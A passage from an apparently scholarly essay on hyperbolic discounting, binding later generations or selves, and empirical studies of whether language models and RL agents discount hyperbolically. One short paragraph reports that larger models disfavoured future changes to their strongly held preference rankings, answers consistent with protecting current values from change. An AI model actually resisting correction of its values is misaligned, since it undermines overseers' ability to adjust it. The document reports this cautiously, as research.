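| Fourth | +60% | −1% |
| Tenth | +183% | −16% |

Gonzalez and colleagues prove in general, for logarithmic utility, that the living gain from binding and everyone born after some date loses. The lower growth does not correct any waste, because the economy in their model was not saving so much that people could consume more at one date without consuming less at another.

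The later generations that lose from the rule would still not vote to repeal it, because every generation, given the wealth it inherits, is 8 percent better off with the rule than without it. They lose because earlier generations, by following the same rule, left them less. A constitution could therefore keep making people poorer than they would have been without it, even though everyone alive at each date supports it.

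Gonzalez and colleagues also consider individuals with a present bias, who discount everything after the present by an extra factor β. This bias works against the government's future bias, and with the numbers used here, the two cancel when β is about 0.72. Binding raises growth and benefits generations born late enough if β is below that value, but harms those generations if β is above it. A founder who thinks β is 0.5 and one who thinks it is 0.8 would therefore disagree about whether the same kind of constitution helps or harms distant descendants.

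Concern for parents does not remove the future bias either, unless it is very strong. In the model of *Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017), people care about both their parents and their children. The bias remains as long as the weights on the two sum to less than 1, which is also the condition for concern about very distant relatives to fade away. Young people are still more reluctant to give up their own consumption for today's old than to have later young people do the same for later old people.

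Gonzalez and colleagues offer an explanation of state pensions that tax the young to pay the old. A government that can't control later saving may still be able to fix how much the old will receive. If θ is above 1, meaning that people strongly dislike unequal consumption, the government will legislate larger transfers to the old, even though this lowers growth and harms infinitely many later generations. Later governments keep the pension because each faces the same problem as the first.

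Both columns of the table probably exaggerate the effects on distant generations. In each model, output is proportional to capital, so a lasting change in the saving rate changes the growth rate forever. If returns fell as capital accumulated, the gap between the two paths would eventually stop growing, though the direction of the effect would still depend on the direction of the bias.

A single person can have a future bias as well. Strotz mentions someone who keeps saving for a planned treat and putting it off, and he calls this miserliness. If an early self forces a later one to take the treat, the selves after that will have less money.

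### People beyond the horizon

Binding can be much worse for later selves if the self who sets the plan gives some dates no weight. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility always weights the current year and the next nine equally and ignores later years. It has 100 units and earns no interest. If no self is bound, each one consumes a tenth of what is left, so consumption is 10 units in the first year, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. In year 11 the agent still has 34.9 units and consumes 3.5 of them. The stock shrinks but never runs out, because the horizon moves forward every year.

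If the agent fixes its weights in year 1, the horizon stops moving. It then consumes 10 units a year for ten years and has nothing left from year 11 on. The first self loses nothing, since it gave no weight to those later years.

The selves in years 2 to 10 consume more than they would have if they had been free to choose, but every one of them would object under its original weights, because the self in year 2 would have counted year 11 and the self in year 10 would have counted year 19. A government that always plans fifty years ahead would do the same to its citizens if it tied its weights to calendar dates. As long as it doesn't, the people of year 51 are protected only because next year's government will start to count them.

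If the agent rewrites its discounting instead of locking up its savings, the self in year 2 will be content to leave nothing for year 11. That self's approval is poor evidence that the rewrite was good for it, because the first self could have produced the same approval for almost any plan. A better test is what the year-2 self would have wanted if the first self had left its preferences alone.

### Whose ranking should count

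Binding is a gain by its author's own ranking whenever the author chooses it and correctly forecasts the results. By this standard, the founder's rule, the constitution that slows growth and the frozen horizon are all gains. Galperti and Strulovici think the present generation's ranking has a stronger claim when it reflects direct concern for all later generations. That is a reasonable argument against ignoring the author's ranking, but it doesn't show why the founder should have more say than a grandchild with exactly the same concern for later generations.

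Strotz thought precommitment could be good or evil depending on whether it began now or later, and he would let people commit themselves to plans that start a couple of years ahead. The delay removes one motive for abuse, and the founder's rule passes this test because it starts with the next generation. But Strotz was considering one person's present bias. A future-biased government's constitution can also start with the next generation and still leave distant generations poorer.

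We could instead approve a rule only if everyone it affects would rank it above general freedom. The founder's rule passes with β = 0.5, but the brothers' trust, the three-day plan, the frozen horizon and the constitution all fail. Unanimity is a convincing reason to accept a rule, but it gives no guidance when some people gain and others lose.

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, propose a compromise between the selves. They start by observing that people discount the past as well as the future. Most of us would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening. So even an exponential discounter, who never abandons a plan, may later wish they had saved more. Caplin and Leahy call the usual approach of maximising today's preferences a "dictatorship of the present", and see no reason to accept dictatorship over time when we reject it among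 people living now.

An agent that lives for two years might begin by giving the first year's utility a weight of 1 and the second year's 0.9. If it discounts the past at the same rate, it will reverse those weights in the second year. A planner who adds the two selves' weights gives each year 1.9, so the planner doesn't discount at all. If the second self doesn't care about the past, the totals are 1 for the first year and 1.9 for the second, and the planner favours the second year. Any planner who gives the second self's preferences some weight will be more patient than the first self. In the published version of *The social discount rate*, Caplin and Leahy therefore describe private choices as the most short-sighted of the plans that can't be changed without making at least one self worse off.

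Treating generations' rankings equally can mean treating the generations themselves very unequally, which is a problem for anyone who wants impartiality between people rather than between their opinions. Suppose we add up the rankings of many generations with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, none of which cares about the past. The first generation's consumption gets a weight of 1, because only that generation cares about it. The second generation's gets 1.45, the third's 1.855, and that of distant generations nearly 5.5, because all the earlier generations care about it too. Caplin and Leahy accept that giving each perspective equal weight does not generally give each period's consumption equal weight.

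Galperti and Strulovici consider a planner that gives less weight to the welfare of later generations. If the weights are 1, α, α² and so on, with α = 0.45 in the running example, the planner's weights on consumption are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The planner is then time-consistent and has every generation save 0.9, including the first. The founder would impose the same rule on later generations but exempt itself. Giving up that exemption would cost the founder about 3 percent of its fortune, but it would still be much better off than if no generation were bound.

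These weights are hard to defend as impartial, since the tenth generation after the founder gets less than a thousandth of the founder's weight. But the result is more attractive, because every generation is better off by its own ranking and the founder obeys the rule it makes for others. If an agent with this kind of present bias binds its successors, it has good reason to bind itself too.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* suggests a different reason to limit what an author may do. Parfit argued that great imprudence is morally wrong, because we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. If our links with a distant self are weak, we can't excuse harming it by saying we are harming only ourselves. On this view, the frozen horizon would be wrong even if one agent lived through all the years.

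But Parfit gave an example that supports the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman, who expects to inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise not to give it, even if he later begs her to. If the middle-aged man who begs her is in a sense someone else, he may have no power to release her from a promise she made to her young husband. Treating selves as different people protects later selves from harm, but it can also give an earlier self a claim that later ones cannot cancel.

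Fels and Zeckhauser make a related case for respecting the wishes of the dead. If no generation considers its ancestors' hopes, none can expect its own to count after it is gone, and all may be worse off. They suggest that a way of guaranteeing such respect could benefit the people it binds as well as those who made the request. This is a good argument for giving an earlier generation's wishes some weight, but every generation that obeys also has wishes for those that follow, so the argument can't justify letting the first generation decide everything.

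## Do existing AI systems discount hyperbolically?

An agent has a reason to bind its later selves or rewrite its discounting only if its discount rate changes with delay. Programmers have deliberately built such agents. Nobody writes a discount function into a language model, so researchers infer one from the model's choices, usually between sums of money. Some models' choices fit a hyperbola. Others depend so heavily on how the question is phrased that no discount function describes them. None of these researchers asked a model again as the payment date approached.

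### A thousand dollars now or more later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered language models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The later sum ranged from $500 to $30,000. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $2,000 at 12 months, a dollar in 12 months has a weight of 1/2. The weights at different delays form a discount curve.

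The discount curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, closely followed a hyperbola, and even the best exponential fitted it poorly. Across several models, the curves of larger models fitted a hyperbola better and an exponential worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models from this analysis if their choices did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

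They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve doesn't show this by itself, because the weight a model gives to the distant future also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a dollar in five years a weight of about 0.016, while an exponential that falls by 1 percent a month gives it about 0.55.

A model's answers may also fit a hyperbola well because it is calculating simple interest. Suppose it adds 50 dollars to a 1,000-dollar payment for every month of delay, which is 5 percent a month. The payment rises to 1,600 dollars after a year and 4,000 after five. The weight at n months is then 1/(1 + 0.05n), an exact hyperbola. With compound interest at the same rate, the payment would be about 1,800 dollars after a year and 18,700 after five, and the curve would be exponential. GPT-4o's answers may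 therefore reflect a rough rule for working out a fair premium.

### Twenty cents and an instruction

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested twelve models with eight questions. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week. The earlier sum fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. The model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose to wait.

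This task can measure patience but cannot distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting, because the two delays never change. Suppose a model is indifferent between 19 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. An exponential discount function that falls by 1.7 percent a week fits this answer, and so does a hyperbolic one with k = 0.018 per week.

The researchers mainly tested whether instructions could change a model's patience. They told each model to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others, then compared the average discount factors over the three-week gap. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to the largest difference the task allowed, 0.33. GPT-4o instead discounted more when told to be future-oriented. Its answers to the same question also varied widely, whereas Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

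DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference. If one sentence can move a model across most of the available range, then the discount factor depends on both the model and its instructions, so it may differ between users. The stakes were only a few cents, which may have added to the noise.

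GPT-4o's choices look orderly in one of these experiments and erratic in the other. The tasks differ in many ways, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it seem unlikely that the model uses one stable discount function for all choices involving time.

### Newer models and other tasks

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a wider test that varied both the sums and the delays. An agent with any ordinary discount function should wait more often as the reward for waiting grows and less often as the delay lengthens. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

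Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, inferred patience from a simulated job search instead of asking about payments. A job seeker who turns down a wage gives up income now for the chance of a better offer, so each refusal is evidence about the discount factor, δ. Suppose offers of 50 and 100 are equally likely in each period, a job lasts forever and being unemployed pays nothing. Refusing 50 then makes sense only if δ is above 2/3. Cook and colleagues found that choices in this task were harder to explain by any consistent preference than choices in one-off games about dividing money. The standard job-search model assumes a constant discount factor, so it can't detect hyperbolic discounting. But the finding is still relevant, because a search over many periods is closer than a one-off game to the planning problems that matter here.

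Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to estimate k in people. The models looked very patient. Gemini and Claude both had k = 0.0016 per day, about an eighth of the figure for a human comparison group. The method assumes a hyperbolic curve to calculate k, so a low k is not evidence that the models discount hyperbolically.

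The researchers then adjusted the later payment in each question, to at most twenty times the immediate payment, until the model changed its answer. Each switching point gives an estimate of k. If the answers followed a single hyperbola, these estimates would be roughly equal.

| | k per day from the questionnaire | Median k from switching points | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
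| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | – | 0.037 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | – | 0.046 | 12 of 27 |
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | – | – |

Qwen3-4B therefore seems about five times as patient as people by one method and less patient by the other. When it reasoned before answering, it chose 31 dollars immediately over 620 dollars in a week. A hyperbolic agent would make that choice only if its k were above 2.7 per day, more than a thousand times the questionnaire estimate. In another case, the model took 47 dollars immediately over 924 dollars in 160 days but chose to wait for 925 dollars, even though its written reasoning was nearly the same both times and all of it favoured taking the money at once.

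In a larger experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a sum of 100,000 to 500,000 dollars in ten years. The questionnaire's estimate for Qwen3-4B, k = 0.0025 per day, again fails to predict the model's choices. At that rate, 20,000 dollars in six months is worth about 13,700 now and 100,000 in ten years about 9,900, so the model should take the smaller sum. It chose the larger one 97 percent of the time. People also tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so this failure alone would not distinguish the model from people.

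Many models' choices depended on the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the distant payment in 94 percent of cases when it came second and in 17 percent when it came first, so its overall figure of 55 percent mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option rather than mild patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were much more consistent, choosing the distant payment in 94 and 88 percent of cases. An exponential discounter with any rate below about 16 percent a year would also choose the distant payment, so these results limit how impatient the two models could be but don't show the shape of their discount curves.

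Other prompts included a time horizon. When it was between one and five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose that payment almost every time, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, did so about half the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models apply a crude cut-off at ten years instead of checking which payments can arrive in time. But the correct answer also changes at ten years, so the results for Claude Opus 4.7, which remained steady at longer horizons, are consistent with either the crude rule or good reasoning.

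*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studied risk instead of time, but its results suggest why discount curves are so hard to measure. Twelve models ranked investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers moved an option within the list or added a clearly worse one. These changes affected a model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. A discount curve consists entirely of points of indifference, where answers are most likely to be unstable. Mazeika and colleagues' usual procedure of swapping the order of the options reduces the effect of order but doesn't address the other influences.

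### Time preference inside a model

Most of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' paper examines the internal workings of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers copied activations from a prompt with one time horizon into the processing of a prompt with another, and measured how much the model's choice shifted. The parts of the model with the largest effects were between layers 17 and 35. A simple classifier using the activations at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99 percent accuracy.

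The researchers then tried to change the preference by taking the direction in the activations that separated long-term from short-term answers and adding a multiple of it while the model was running. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer over the short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The model's longer written answers also changed, from dealing with the most urgent problem to setting out a strategy. Even stronger interventions made its writing worse.

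This is good evidence that the model has an internal feature that influences such choices, but weaker evidence of a discount function. The researchers scored the altered model on its writing and on how likely it was to give long-term answers, so we don't know whether the intervention lowered k, changed the shape of the curve or simply made the model more likely to use words associated with the long term. The same layers also contained unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far.

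If the method became more precise, developers could adjust a model's patience without retraining it. Retraining may also work. Buchanan and Foster gave a model a chosen degree of risk aversion by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). They did not try this with discounting, but their result suggests that a model need not keep the time preference it picks up by default.

### Would a model change its mind?

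A discount rate that falls with delay, measured in one sitting, implies that an agent will later reverse its choice only if the agent would choose the same way between the same rewards and delays whenever it was asked. Halevy's experiment showed that people often fail this condition. A language model may come closer to meeting it. Its parameters normally stay fixed after release, so the same prompt should produce the same mix of answers in March and in September.

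A model that applied the same hyperbolic discount function to every question phrased in terms of delay could therefore reverse its choice between two distant payments as they got closer, like the agent that planned to wait for 110 dollars but then took 100.

Nobody has shown that a real model does this. Mazeika and colleagues always offered one of the two sums immediately, so they never tested a choice between two delayed payments. Mazyaki and colleagues used one pair of delays and, like Rios-Sialer and colleagues, left multi-turn conversations to future work. Because answers vary so much with the order of the options, we can't safely predict a model's choice between two distant payments from a curve based on choices where one payment was immediate.

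If a model gave opposite answers in two separate conversations, it would not have abandoned a plan in the ordinary sense, because the second conversation would contain no record of the first. A better test would be to give an agent a long task and a record of its earlier decision, move the date forward, and check whether it keeps to the decision when nothing else has changed. The agent might keep to its plan just because it had the plan in front of it, much as McClennen's resolute agent would. For an AI system that works from its own notes, this effect may matter more than any discount curve fitted to its answers about money.

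Mazeika and colleagues asked models about changes in their own preferences, though not about time. They described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had flipped. The larger the model, the more it disfavoured flips in rankings it held strongly. An agent that wanted to protect today's weights from its later selves would answer this way, but the researchers note that these answers do not show that models resist changes to their values in practice.

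### Where the answers might come from

Language models learn from text written by people, who discount money roughly hyperbolically and write about their choices. Larger models imitate human text better, so imitation alone could explain why the hyperbola fitted them more closely. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's choices between pairs of life stories predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did. The stories differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. The result doesn't concern discounting, but it shows that a model can reproduce typical human preferences closely.

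A model that imitates human writing may not reproduce how people behave, because much writing about patience is advice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a person addicted to heroin, a group that discounts more steeply than other people. When it reasoned first, the model mostly chose to wait, and explained that delaying gratification might help with recovery. It even chose to receive 54 dollars in 117 days rather than the same amount immediately. Cook and colleagues found signs in models' written reasoning that the models recognised standard economics problems, and warn that a model may answer like an economics student instead of responding to the situation it is given.

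The answers may also reflect beliefs about money. A model that requires a larger payment when it comes later could be allowing for interest or for the chance that the payment never arrives. If that chance is unknown, sensible discount weights can be hyperbolic without any later reversal of preference. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to explain their choices, only Grok mentioned a calculation with an interest or discount rate. Qwen3-4B's contradictions show that such explanations are poor evidence of what produced a choice.

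A language model also has no obvious use for 1,000 dollars. Its choice may be a guess about what a user would want, and it could plan its own work quite differently. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60 percent of the time when answering open-ended questions. Their stated preferences therefore had some connection to their freer choices, but nobody has tested whether a model's discount curve predicts how it divides its effort between quick and slow results.

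### An agent that always starts tomorrow

This guesswork is unnecessary for agents that plan by an explicit formula. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that knew exactly how its environment worked. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4 or choose another action, which gave nothing the first five times in a row and 1,000 the sixth.

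Patient agents started the sequence at once, repeated it throughout and collected 33,000. Impatient ones took the small reward from the second step on and collected 792. At one hyperbolic setting, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then start the sequence, but it never started. Its total was also 792, so the rewards alone would not distinguish it from an agent that had never planned to collect the 1,000.

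The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with k = 10 per step and a working program that, like the paper's agent, looks ten steps ahead. If the agent starts now, the large reward arrives in five steps and is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. Taking 4 now and starting at the next step is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4. Waiting two steps is worth only 18.4, so the agent plans to start at the next step. When that step comes, the figures are the same, so the agent makes the naive agent's mistake and delays again.

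(The parameter values that Lamont and colleagues report are unreliable. In the longer version of the paper, agents become patient as k rises, which contradicts the formula. Lamont and colleagues have the direction right in the published version, but at the setting where they report procrastination, the formula values starting at once at 100 and waiting a step at 88.7, so the agent should have started.)

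The researchers also tried date-anchored weights, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the simulation began. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to mix in the long sequence, and eventually followed only the long sequence. It collected 15,412 in reward, and the researchers detected no departures from its plans. Given the earlier discussion of rewriting, we would expect this growing patience from a hyperbolic agent that had fixed its weights at the start.

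### Why learning programs usually discount exponentially

Lamont and colleagues' agent knew its environment. In reinforcement learning, a program has to find out by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Almost all such programs discount exponentially, largely because it makes learning easier. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted total is

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … = r₀ + δ · (r₁ + δr₂ + …).

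The part in brackets is the total that the program will calculate one step later. The program can therefore estimate a situation's value from the next reward and its estimate for the next situation, without following every possible future to the end. This relation is called the Bellman equation.

The relation does not hold for hyperbolic weights. With k = 1, the total is r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/3 + …, but one step later the program calculates r₁ + r₂/2 + …. Halving the second total gives r₁ the right weight but gives r₂ a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and no other multiple works for both.

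A constant discount factor δ also helps the estimates converge. When a program knows its environment and updates all its estimates together, each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ. With δ = 0.9, at most about half a percent of the original error remains after fifty rounds.

The agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* keeps these advantages while discounting hyperbolically. It learns values for many constant discount factors by ordinary methods and combines them, as Moghimi and colleagues' agents do. *UGAE* (2023) describes a way to use non-exponential discounting when estimating how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. These methods show that developers can deliberately train hyperbolic agents, but they give no reason to think that agents trained in the usual way have become hyperbolic.

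### A training discount is not a preference

A system trained with exponential discounting need not have exponential preferences. The training discount determines which behaviour the training rewards, and quite different discount factors can reward the same behaviour. In Lamont and colleagues' environment, an agent with δ = 0.9 values the first large reward at 590 and a lifetime of small ones at 40, while an agent with δ = 0.99 values them at 951 and 400. Both agents therefore start the sequence immediately. A network trained to copy either agent would behave the same way, so its behaviour there would not reveal which factor the developers had used.

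*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* derives a more general result from axioms for rational choice that allow the discount factor to vary with the situation and the action, and even to exceed 1 for a while. For any preferences that satisfy these axioms, there is a decision problem with a fixed discount factor below 1 that gives the best behaviour its true value, although it can give worse behaviour the wrong value. A developer could therefore train with a constant discount factor and still get the behaviour that is best under preferences with no constant discount rate.

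Whether a system still uses its discount factor after training depends on how it works. Lamont and colleagues' program applies its discount function whenever it makes a plan, including in any new environment. A trained network may have learned only which action to take in each situation. If developers trained one with δ = 0.3 in the same environment, it would learn to take the small reward. In a different environment, it might act patiently, impatiently or inconsistently, because it need not have learned the number 0.3 or any rule that uses it.

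For language models, the connection is even weaker. They learn much of their behaviour by predicting text, which involves no discounted reward. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, but any discount there applies to each step of text or action, whereas the 60 months in Mazeika and colleagues' question are words in a prompt. A model can answer that question with a single letter whether it takes the money now or waits, so a per-step discount would treat both answers alike.

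The training discount could matter more for a model trained as an agent on long tasks, where a slow method takes more steps to reach its reward than a quick one. Heavy discounting would then favour quick methods, and the model might keep favouring them in later work. To find out whether it had also acquired a time preference, researchers would have to have it carry out unfamiliar tasks with delays of different lengths.
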